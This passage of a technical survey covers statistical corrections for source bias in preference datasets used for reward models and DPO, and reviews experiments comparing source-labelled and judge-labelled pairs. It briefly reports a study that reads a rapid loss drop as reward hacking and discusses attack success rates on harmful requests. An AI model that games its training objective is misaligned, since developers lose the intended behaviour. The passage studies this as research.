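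Suppose a judge compares a strong model's answers with a weaker model's, and the strong model wins 70% of the time. The developer suspects that many of the weaker model's wins are labelling errors, and keeps only about one in eight of those wins, chosen at random. The strong model now wins 95% of the remaining pairs. To correct for the deletions, the developer gives each pair the strong model won a weight of $0.70/0.95 = 0.74$ and each pair it lost a weight of $0.30/0.05 = 6$. With enough data, training on the weighted pairs gives the same score as training on the unfiltered pairs would have given.

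The other remedy leaves the observations alone and adjusts the log-odds. If $\tau$ is the population share of an outcome and $\bar y$ its sample share, King and Zeng's correction subtracts

$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

from the constant term of the logistic regression. In the example this is $\ln 19 - \ln(7/3) = 2.10$. A Bradley-Terry score has no constant term to adjust, so the 2.10 has to go into the loss instead, as an offset:

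$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) + 2.10\,s\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the stronger model's response won and −1 if the weaker model's did. The offset accounts for the filtering's effect on which response won, so the score only has to account for the rest.

Without either correction, the score has to account for the 2.10, and it can do so only through features that reveal the source. When two answers are equally good, the strong model's answer wins half the time before filtering and 89% of the time after. If the strong model uses lists in 90% of its answers and the weaker one in 10%, those equally good pairs alone would give lists a weight of about 2.0, even though the judge didn't care about format.

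Both remedies need the population share, which is easy to find for wars. A developer who filtered a dataset also knows it, but someone who downloads the result may not. If they know only that the strong model originally won between 60% and 80% of comparisons, the offset could be anywhere from 2.54 (at 60%) to 1.56 (at 80%). King and Zeng extended their methods to shares known only within a range, in which case the answers are also ranges. A simpler solution for preference data would be to judge a random sample of fresh pairs and count the strong model's wins.

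The weights also assume that upsets were deleted at random, but a real filter may not work that way. For example, a developer might delete an upset only when a reward model strongly disagrees with it. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) shows that the offset still works if the filter depends on the features of each observation, provided that the offset does too. For a preference pair, the offset becomes the log of the probability of keeping that pair if the strong model won, minus the log of the probability of keeping it if the strong model lost. A developer who records the filtering rule can compute this offset exactly.

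Weights become unstable when few upsets remain after filtering. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With weights of 0.74 and 6, 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 4,300. If the filter had left the strong model winning 99.5% of pairs, the 50 remaining losses would each get a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would fall to about 540. One mislabelled upset would then count as much as 85 ordinary wins. If the developer discarded every loss, the sample share of losses is zero, so their weight is undefined. The offset is then infinite, so it doesn't help either.

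### McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives

The second formula comes from the study of where people live. A household chooses one dwelling out of perhaps hundreds of thousands, too many for an investigator to describe. *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) showed that it is enough to record the chosen dwelling and a few others, as long as the analysis accounts for how the investigator picked the others.

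Suppose the household chooses dwelling $i$ from the full set with probability proportional to $e^{V_i}$, where $V_i$ is the dwelling's utility. The investigator then assembles a small set $D$ that includes the chosen dwelling. Write $\pi(D \mid i)$ for the probability of assembling exactly this set when $i$ is the choice. Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out the derivation, which is an application of Bayes' rule. The probability that the household chose $i$ and the investigator assembled $D$ is proportional to $\pi(D \mid i)\,e^{V_i}$. Dividing by the sum of the same product over every dwelling in $D$ gives the probability that $i$ was the choice, given the set:

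$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{V_i + \log \pi(D\mid i)}}{\sum_{j\in D} e^{V_j+\log\pi(D\mid j)}}$$

The correction adds a term to each option's utility, the log of the probability that the investigator would have drawn this set if the household had chosen that option. If the investigator adds one other dwelling picked uniformly at random, this probability is the same for both dwellings and the correction cancels. McFadden calls this uniform conditioning. Uniform sampling often wastes data, because most dwellings are too far away for the household to have considered. Investigators therefore prefer to sample nearby dwellings more often. Without the correction, the estimates would then understate how much people value being close, because the rejected dwellings are closer than a typical dwelling.

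McFadden also requires positive conditioning, which means every option in the set could have been chosen. If $\pi(D \mid j)$ is zero for some $j$ in the set, $\log \pi(D \mid j)$ is minus infinity.

A preference pair is a set of two options, so the formula applies to it and explains several earlier results. When a developer picks two responses and then asks a judge to compare them, the probability of assembling the pair doesn't depend on which one wins. This is uniform conditioning, so judge-labelled pairs from different sources need no correction. When the developer deletes seven upsets in eight, the pair is eight times more likely to be in the dataset if the strong model's response won, so the correction is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The offset from the previous section is therefore a special case of McFadden's correction. Deleting every upset violates positive conditioning.

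### Chosen and rejected responses from separate pools

In many datasets, the chosen response is selected without being compared to the rejected one. For example, a developer might sample four answers from a strong model, keep the one a reward model scores highest, and use a weaker model's answer as the rejected response. The pair then reflects both a judgement and a difference between sources, and McFadden's formula shows how to separate them.

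Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the first source writes response $y$, with the prompt left out of the notation. Suppose selection makes the distribution of chosen responses proportional to $q(y)\,e^{u(y)}$, so that $u$ measures how strongly the selection favoured each response. The rejected responses come from another source with distribution $g$. In McFadden's terms, the "utility" of a response is $u(y) + \log q(y)$. If $a$ is the chosen response, the probability that the rejected one is $b$ is $g(b)$, and the other way round it is $g(a)$. Substituting these gives

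$$P(a \text{ chosen} \mid \{a,b\}) = \sigma\left(u(a) - u(b) + \log\frac{q(a)}{g(a)} - \log\frac{q(b)}{g(b)}\right)$$

An uncorrected reward model therefore learns $u + \log(q/g)$, in line with the density-ratio theorem. If the loss includes $\log(q/g)$ as an offset for each response, the score learns only $u$. The same offset works in DPO, where it is added to the usual difference of log-ratios inside the logistic function.

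This pairwise form is derived from McFadden's 1978 result about dwellings and does not appear in his paper. Subtracting $\log g$ is standard in noise-contrastive estimation, where Ma and Collins subtract each response's log-probability under the noise distribution. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) does the same with a noise distribution that depends on the input, as a rejected source depends on the prompt. Subtracting only $\log g$ would leave the score equal to $u + \log q$, which still contains all the first source's habits. Subtracting $\log q$ as well is necessary when the aim is to learn what the selection favoured rather than to imitate the chosen responses.

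The example of lists and correctness shows what this does. Suppose a judge reads source A's answers, keeps every correct one and discards three out of four wrong ones, regardless of format. This multiplies the odds of correctness by 4, from 4 to 16, so 94% of the surviving answers are correct. The developer pairs them with unselected answers from source B:

| Feature | Rate in A's answers | Rate after selection | Rate in B's answers | Uncorrected weight | Offset | Corrected weight |
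|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is correct | 80% | 94% | 60% | 2.37 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Uses a list | 90% | 90% | 10% | 4.39 | 4.39 | 0 |

The corrected weight on correctness is $\ln 4$, which matches the judge's weight exactly. The uncorrected score gives a wrong list a 0.88 probability of beating a correct plain answer, while the corrected score gives the correct plain answer a 0.80 probability of winning.

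The correction should also work with best-of-$N$ selection. If the rejected answers come from a weaker model, the offset would remove the difference between the models. The remaining score would be the same as when one model writes both responses, and that score ranks answers by quality.

The correction is right only for pairs assembled this way. If a developer applied it to ordinary judge-labelled pairs from A and B, where the two sampling probabilities already cancel, a judge indifferent to format would appear to dislike lists, with a weight of −4.39. Someone using a published dataset therefore needs to know both which models wrote the responses and whether the judge compared the two responses in each pair or selected the chosen ones beforehand.

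### Getting the probabilities

The offset for one pair depends on four probabilities, one for each response under each source. If both sources are open-weight models, anyone can compute these by running the text through the models. The prompt, including any system prompt, and the sampling temperature must match those used when the source generated its response. For example, UltraFeedback gave its models randomly drawn principles to follow, so a probability computed from the user's question alone would be wrong.

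The correction uses the probability that a source would produce a given response, and human writers have no such probabilities. Closed models do, but a developer who can obtain only a model's output can't compute the probability it assigns to a response from another source, which half of the correction's terms require. The developer could substitute an open model for the closed model or the human writer, but the substitute would write differently from the real source, and that difference would remain in the score.

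Another option is to estimate the ratio from samples. A reward model trained on unselected answers from A as chosen and answers from B as rejected learns $\log(q/g)$. Its scores can then serve as the offset in a second round of training on the selected answers. Any error in the first round carries over to the second. If the first model gives lists a weight of 3.9 instead of 4.39, a weight of 0.49 on lists remains, and DPO with a small $\beta$ would amplify it.

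The offset correction is mainly useful to someone who inherits a dataset whose discarded answers are gone, but who can still run both models. A developer who has unselected answers from A, and a judge to select among them, could avoid the problem by pairing A's selected answers with its discarded ones.

### A bias term tested on preference data

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested a closely related idea. Their concern was the bias of annotators and not the source of the responses, but they also added a term to DPO's log-odds. The developer declares an attribute, such as being long or containing formatting, and each annotator $k$ gets a parameter $\theta_k$ for how much they favour it. If $\delta$ is 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the others, the loss becomes

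$$-\log\sigma\Big(\Delta + \theta_k\big(\delta(y^+) - \delta(y^-)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the usual DPO difference. Training fits the bias parameters together with the language model. When an annotator picks the response that their bias favours, the pair teaches the model less, because the bias already explains part of the choice. When the annotator picks against the bias, the pair teaches it more.

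In one test, they added signatures to UltraFeedback responses, with first names that signalled a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured some names over others. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from even odds to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. The effect may be smaller partly because they counted a response as long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, so the bias term couldn't account for a preference for slightly longer responses. When they declared only one of two biased attributes, the model still learned the bias in the other, and the correction for the declared one was also incomplete.

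In Ferrara and colleagues' theory, the votes determine how biased each annotator is ($\theta_k$) relative to the others, but not how biased they all are on average. If every $\theta_k$ falls by the same amount and the reward for the attribute rises by that amount, every predicted judgement stays the same. So the votes can't show whether annotators share a bias towards lists or whether lists are better. In the experiments, the bias parameters absorbed the shared preference because training started from the reference model with every $\theta_k$ at zero. A developer can instead choose a target, such as the attribute appearing in half of all responses, and fix an offset that achieves it. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between these options normative, since the labels don't determine which is right.

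Declaring the source itself as the attribute makes the labelling rule in source-labelled data behave like an annotator who always picks source A, for whom the best $\theta_k$ is infinite. This is the same failure as the missing Manski-Lerman weight.

### Why reweighting can't separate source from quality

In a purely source-labelled dataset, nobody selected the chosen responses, so $u$ is zero. The uncorrected score and the offset are both $\log(q/g)$, so subtracting the offset leaves zero. In the example, the weight on lists falls from 4.39 to zero, but the weight on correctness also falls, from 0.98 to zero. The formula has worked as designed, because the data contain no judgement for it to recover.

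If the source always determines which response is chosen, no formula can recover readers' preferences from the dataset alone. For example, one group of readers may want correct answers and not care about format, while another wants lists and doesn't care whether they are correct. A developer who serves either group collects an answer from source A and one from source B for each prompt and marks A's as chosen. The two datasets have the same distribution because neither group's preferences affected them. Any method that uses only the dataset, whether it applies weights, offsets or a larger network, will therefore produce the same score for both groups, and that score can't be right for both.

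The developer knows that readers like A's answers better on average, but many different tastes are consistent with that. A is correct 20 percentage points more often than B and uses lists 80 points more often. If a correct answer is worth $c$ and a list is worth $l$, A is better on average whenever $0.2c + 0.8l$ is positive. This is true for readers who value only correctness, for readers who value only lists, and for readers who value correctness at 1 and lists at −0.2. A model trained on these pairs would give the last group lists nearly every time, even though they dislike them.

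Another objection is that one can balance the format directly. Giving more weight to A's plain answers and B's lists, until each source uses lists half the time, reduces the weight on lists to zero and leaves the weight on correctness at 0.98. This separates the two features only because someone decided beforehand that lists are a habit and correctness is quality, and that decision brings in evidence from outside the data. The same procedure could equally be used to balance correctness and keep lists. It also doesn't correct for habits that nobody has identified.

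Balancing also reduces the effective sample size. The 1% of pairs in which A's plain answer beats B's list would each get a weight of 25, and 10,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,300 equally weighted ones. Balancing three independent features with the same rates would leave the equivalent of 22 pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general requirement in terms of causal inference. They treat a prompt and its two responses as a treatment given to a person, whose choice is the outcome. To predict choices on new pairs, they assume, among other things, first that the recorded label is the choice the person would make when shown that pair, and second that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, the two responses may come from different distributions. Source-labelled data violate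 the first assumption because nobody made a choice, and judge-labelled data may violate the second.

The missing evidence has to come from outside the source-labelled pairs. The most direct kind is a set of judged comparisons in which each source wins some and loses some, and both sources give both list-like and plain answers. Argilla's rescoring of orca_dpo_pairs added evidence of this kind, since the weaker model won some of the comparisons.

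### When the sources barely overlap

Between perfect overlap and none, the data determine the answer in principle but may need to be very large. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to instruction-following, labelled pairs by it, and trained reward models that saw only the text. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the models on similar pairs and on pairs where the correlation was negative:

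| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the damage. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the third row. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the problem is a shortage of informative examples and not a true failure of identification, because some pairs still separate the two features even at a correlation of 0.9.

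Their other experiment removed the overlap completely. They used a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair has a label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and trained models to predict either one on request. When the training data contained helpfulness labels only for prompts from the helpful subset, and harmlessness labels only for prompts from the harmless subset, accuracy was just below 55% when the label and subset were swapped, where guessing gives 50%. An architecture with a separate output for each objective, trained to hide the type of prompt from those outputs, helped considerably when there was some overlap but didn't help when there was none.

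Overlap is especially hard to achieve with language. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study analyses that adjust for many characteristics at once. Adding characteristics makes an analysis more likely to cover every confounder, but it also makes the treatment someone received easier to predict from those characteristics. Many modern estimators require strict overlap, meaning the predicted probability of treatment always lies between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can identify the treatment with accuracy above $1-\eta$.

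If the treatment is the source of a response, a classifier offers a simple check: when it can tell two models' answers apart 99% of the time, $\eta$ is at most 0.01. Strict overlap is also very hard to satisfy for long texts. With equal numbers of responses from each source and $\eta = 0.1$, neither source may be more than nine times as likely as the other to write any response. A 200-token response reaches that limit when one source's probability is, on average, only about 1.1% higher per token. In the earlier example with a 5% difference per token, the ratio was over 17,000.

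These results apply to estimating average treatment effects with almost no assumptions about the outcome. A reward model does rely on assumptions, such as that lists have a similar value across many prompts, and it needs less overlap if those assumptions are right. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar exception, in which the treatment depends on the characteristics only through a short summary, so overlap in that summary is enough. For preference data, this would mean assuming that a few known features capture everything that distinguishes the sources, which is hard to believe when the sources are two language models.

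Offsets avoid the enormous weights that poor overlap produces, but they don't add information. In the lists example, 81% of the pairs have a list from A and a plain answer from B. With the offset of 4.39, A's list is expected to be chosen almost every time, whatever the judge thinks of lists. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, such a pair carries only about a twentieth as much information as one where either answer is equally likely to be chosen. The corrected estimate of the judge's format preference therefore depends mainly on a few unusual pairs.

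### When the model is too simple

The claim that sampling by outcome changes only the constant term depends on the model having the right form. Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show how badly it can fail otherwise. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% has a family history of the disease. For people without a family history, oatmeal lowers the log-odds of illness from −5 to −10. For people with one, it raises them from −4 to −1. The fitted model has one weight for oatmeal and one for family history, so it can't represent oatmeal lowering the risk in one group and raising it in the other.

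When they fit this model to the whole population, oatmeal appears harmful, with an odds ratio of about 4.0. It appears protective, with an odds ratio of about 0.44, when they instead fit the model to equal numbers of ill and well people and apply the standard correction. This is textbook case-control sampling, and a larger sample wouldn't change either result.

The groups whose outcomes are uncertain have the most influence on a logistic regression's fit. In the whole population, almost nobody without a family history falls ill, with or without oatmeal, so that group has little influence on the weight on oatmeal. Adding more ill people to the sample raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount, which makes the outcomes in that group less certain and gives it more influence. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds afterwards doesn't undo this change.

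Filtering upsets does the same to a reward model. Suppose the strong model wins half the time on some prompts and only 11% of the time on others. Before filtering, a pair from the first group has about 2.6 times as much influence on the fit as a pair from the second. After the developer deletes seven in eight upsets and adds the offset of 2.10, the two kinds of pair have equal influence. This makes no difference if the reward model is flexible enough to be right about both groups. If it has to compromise, for example because it can't tell prompts where lists help from prompts where they hurt, the filtered data lead to a different compromise.

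Weighting doesn't have this problem, because the weighted sample represents the original population even when the model is misspecified, but its estimates have higher variance. King and Zeng, who regard misspecified models as normal in social science, prefer weighting in most cases when the population share is known. They warn that the usual standard errors for weighted estimates are badly wrong and need correcting. Preferring weighting seems reasonable for reward models too, as long as the filter has kept enough upsets to avoid extreme weights.

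Fithian and Hastie instead choose more carefully which observations to discard. They use a rough pilot model to predict each outcome, then keep each observation with probability equal to the absolute difference between the prediction and the actual outcome. They fit a model to the remaining observations and add the pilot's weights to the fitted weights. The result converges to the same answer as a fit to the full dataset if the pilot does, even when the model has the wrong form. When the form is right, the variance is exactly twice that of the full-dataset fit, however small the sample. If the procedure keeps observations at five times the basic rate, the variance is 20% higher than that of the full-dataset fit.

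For preference pairs, the pilot would be an existing reward model, and the developer would mostly keep pairs whose labels that model gave a low probability. This is the opposite of deleting upsets. It preserves the judge's decisions, including the mistakes, so a developer who distrusts the low-probability labels would have to check them before using this method.

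## Experiments that change the sources and keep the prompts

The theory predicts what a model would learn from each kind of pair with enough data and training. To find out what happens in practice, researchers can keep the prompts and the starting model fixed, build the response pairs in several ways, and compare the models trained on each set. In most such experiments, models trained on source-labelled pairs did worse than those trained on judge-labelled pairs, and sometimes worse than before training. The reason is harder to establish, because changing how the pairs are made usually changes several things at once.

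### Revised answers and fresh answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, ran an early test of this kind. They used 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to build four datasets for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 29,000 to 32,000 pairs after filtering.

Two of the datasets are source-labelled, with GPT-4-turbo's answer chosen and Llama's own answer rejected. In CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), GPT-4-turbo edits Llama's answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copies whatever needs no correction. In Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer from scratch. The other two are judge-labelled. One pairs two of Llama's own answers, with GPT-4-turbo as judge, and the other pairs existing UltraFeedback answers from other models.

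One CLAIR prompt includes a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer counts only two. GPT-4-turbo's revision corrects the number and keeps the outline, but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Chosen responses therefore still show some of GPT-4-turbo's habits, though fewer than answers it writes from scratch. On average, the two responses in a CLAIR pair share 43% of their combined distinct tokens, compared with 24% in Stronger Preferred.

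The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version before this training. The researchers made 18 passes over each dataset and saved the model after each one. The table gives the change in score at the best of these checkpoints, for June and then August:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | Supervised training on chosen responses |
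|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 | +0.65 / +2.70 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | +2.45 / +5.05 |
| Llama's own answers, judged | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +0.65 / +4.20 |
| Other models' answers, judged | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 | −1.95 / +2.85 |

APO-zero, one of the paper's own objectives, has the loss $-\sigma(r(y^+)) + \sigma(r(y^-))$, where $r(y)$ is DPO's score. It explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response $y^+$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y^-$. DPO only widens the gap between the two scores, so it can lower both probabilities.

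On the June questions, DPO on Stronger Preferred lost at least 5.00 points at every checkpoint and 6.94 on average. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain a loss this large at all 18 checkpoints. CLAIR's best gain, 7.65 points, came from APO-zero, so comparing it with this loss would exaggerate the effect of the data. With DPO on both datasets, CLAIR scored 5.6 points higher than Stronger Preferred on the June questions and 8.2 points higher on the August questions. The judged pairs of Llama's own answers did better than CLAIR under DPO. More than half of CLAIR's gain came from TriviaQA questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, while accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

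Supervised training on the chosen responses from Stronger Preferred improved the model, so those responses were good enough to learn from. This training makes the chosen responses more likely without using the rejected ones, and would ideally reproduce GPT-4-turbo's distribution. In this experiment, the rejected responses came from the reference model and $\beta$ was 0.1. Under these conditions, DPO's theoretical optimum overshoots GPT-4-turbo's distribution and exaggerates whatever distinguishes GPT-4-turbo from Llama. The drop in score under DPO is consistent with this overshoot. A less likely cause is that DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, because APO-zero is designed to prevent that and also lost points.

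The comparison with CLAIR supports the same explanation. On the August questions, GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers worked better than its revisions for supervised training (+5.05 against +2.70), but much worse for DPO, which contrasted them with Llama's own answers (−3.10 against +5.05). The June results show the same reversal, but some of the June figures for supervised training look unreliable because the paper gives identical numbers for two datasets and, for another, a best score below the average.

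These results are hard to reconcile with the argument by Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In the dataset of other models' answers, about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO on this dataset still improved the model, while DPO on GPT-4-turbo's answers made it worse.

Both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred have the greatest possible asymmetry, since a fixed source always supplies the chosen response, so asymmetry alone can't explain why one helped and the other didn't. One possible reason is that more of the text in a CLAIR pair cancels in the loss, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences to learn. But a revision is also closer to what Llama would write, and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses may differ between the datasets.

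### Seven ways to build safety data

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first gave each model supervised training on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on the pairs.

With general prompts from UltraFeedback, the construction barely affected average scores on five benchmarks, which differed by at most two points for any one model. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. After training with GPT-4o's responses as chosen, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored lower on MMLU than after training on its own responses (37% against 43%) but higher on TruthfulQA (50% against 39%). These benchmarks are also usually multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about how a model writes.

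The differences were large with safety prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
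| Human-preferred response from SafeRLHF | Model's own | Source | 64% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Source | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | Source | 50% | 54.8% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 26% | 28.3% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 30% | 22.2% |
| SafeRLHF's original | SafeRLHF's original | Human annotators | 27% | 25.7% |
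| Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model | 16% | 14.3% |

A rate based on 100 requests has a standard error of up to 5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between 26% and 30%, but not the one between 56% and 16%. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF produced the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but the table suggests that the labelling rule matters at least as much. All three source-labelled datasets led to average rates above 50%. All four judge-labelled datasets led to average rates below 30%, even though three of them mix responses from several models.

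The ranking among the judged datasets also depends on how attack success is measured. The paper includes a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase. By this measure, training on the eleven-model pool worked better than training on the model's own responses, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's scores are probably more trustworthy, since a model can decline a request without using those phrases. The models trained on the pool may just have learned the stock phrases, which would itself be a case of learning a source's habits.

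The training curves are consistent with the theory about source labels. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, DPO's loss dropped from 0.69 to nearly zero within the first few steps, meaning the model could already distinguish chosen from rejected responses almost every time. When the model itself wrote both responses, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the training objective without learning what the developers intended.

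To test how easily chosen and rejected responses could be told apart, they trained a linear classifier to label single responses as one or the other. For the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores for the model's own pairs overlapped much more. Across all the models and datasets, the attack success rate was lowest when the classifier separated the two sides moderately well. They argue that very separable pairs offer a superficial shortcut, while pairs that are very hard to separate contain little or contradictory information about safety.

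A moderate optimum is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The most separable datasets were also source-labelled, so separability may only be a marker for the labelling rule. High separability also isn't always a fault. If every chosen response declined a harmful request and every rejected one complied, a classifier could probably separate them easily, and that difference would be what the developer wanted to teach. The training curves are ambiguous too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked scores on 100 held-out pairs from each of their datasets and found very similar curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, even though the two datasets had opposite effects on accuracy.

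### Controls that didn't restore safety

If superficial differences between the two sides cause the harm, removing the obvious ones should help. Wang and colleagues tried this on pairs with a human-preferred response as chosen and the model's own as rejected. The attack success rate after training on the uncorrected pairs was 51%, which matches the figure for Llama-2-7B. They tested three corrections separately:

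| Correction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Remove leftover format markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Keep only pairs whose two responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant | 53% |

None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance, and none is close to the 10% that Llama-2-7B reached with its own ranked responses. This is evidence against any simple explanation in which length, formatting or relevance causes the damage.

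The corrections may have failed because the two sources differ in many more ways than these, so a model that loses one clue can rely on the others. Matching average lengths may also leave length informative in individual pairs. But these explanations make the hypothesis hard to refute, because one can blame any failed correction on a trait that nobody measured. Running the linear classifier again on the corrected pairs would have helped, since almost perfect separation would have shown that other clues remained.

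Wrong labels could also explain the failure, even if style played no role. The source rule marks the model's own response as rejected even when it is safe. The models had already had safety training, so they presumably declined some of the harmful requests, and DPO would then have made those refusals less likely. Correcting for style would not fix these labels, but a reward model could by marking the safer response as chosen. Wang and colleagues give no attack success rates for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the source-labelled pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

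### The same pairs with different labels

Huang and Goyal came closer to isolating the labelling rule. They took their judged pairs from Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B and made a second version in which Gemma's response was always chosen. The two versions differ only in the labels of roughly 30% of the pairs. For comparison, they also built same-source datasets by pairing the responses that the reward model ranked best and worst out of five from one model.

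The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, after an adjustment for length:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Model's own responses, judged | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma's responses, judged | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral's responses, judged | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma against Mistral, judged | 14.1% | 20.0% |
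| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 17.8% |

The 17.8% comes from the paper's appendix. The main table has 10.3%, which the appendix lists for a different pair of sources.

Always choosing Gemma gave worse results than judging each pair, and the difference was larger on tests with known answers. Llama-2 scored 24.6% on MixEval-Hard before training, 25.7% after training with judged labels and 20.6% with fixed labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its scores were 23.3%, 22.2% and 18.6%, in the same order. The one exception was on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, where Llama-3.2 scored slightly higher with fixed labels (14.9%) than with judged labels (13.6%).

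Mixing the sources made much less difference when a reward model supplied the labels. The mixed pairs and the Mistral-only pairs had nearly the same average reward margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The mixed pairs gave a slightly lower win rate for Llama-2 and a slightly higher one for Llama-3.2. This fits the earlier argument that judging each pair removes much, but not necessarily all, of the bias.

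Even this comparison doesn't isolate source bias. Always choosing Gemma's response makes the source a perfect predictor of the label, but it also reverses the label wherever the reward model scored Mistral's response higher, which halves the average reward margin. Reversing a random quarter of the judged labels would also halve the margin, but the source would no longer perfectly predict the label. If training on those labels worked as badly as always choosing Gemma, wrong labels would be enough to explain the result. Huang and Goyal didn't include this control.

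Llama-2 did show direct signs of having learned Gemma's habits. After training with fixed labels, it wrote shorter responses with more emojis, bold text and bullet points. Markers for bold text and bullets were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. The evidence that the emojis came from the training pairs is weaker, because the token that the paper names as an emoji in both comparisons is a line break in Llama's vocabulary.

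Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between Llama-2's responses before and after training. With judged labels, 28.7% of the differences were improvements in relevant qualities such as correctness or helpfulness, compared with 18.8% with fixed labels. The corresponding shares in the training pairs were much closer, at 39.9% and 36.3%.

A separate test on GSM8K used human-written solutions as chosen responses and Llama-2's own solutions as rejected ones. After training, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat sentences full of meaningless calculations. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the trained model also produced more digits, so it had learned to imitate the look of correct solutions without learning to solve the problems.

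### Closer pairs from the same two sources

The CLAIR results suggested that pairs work better when the two responses are similar. Huang and Goyal tested this without any editing. Their metric, DCRM (distance-calibrated reward margin), compares the desired difference in a pair with the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. The metric is high when one response is clearly better but the two are otherwise alike.

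The researchers sampled several responses each from Gemma and Mistral, then picked the pair with the highest DCRM that had one response from each model. Picking the pair with the largest reward margin from the same samples gave AlpacaEval win rates of 16.2% for Llama-2 and 21.7% for Llama-3.2. Picking by DCRM, which also accounts for distance, raised them to 16.8% and 24.5%. Similarity helped only when combined with a difference in quality. For pairs of Llama-2's own responses, picking the most similar ones and ignoring the rewards gave Llama-2 a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% when picking by DCRM.

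### More sources without a judge

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sources. They started from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Several models had written the responses in the dataset, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts and regenerated every response with two models from one family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. This method is known as delta learning.

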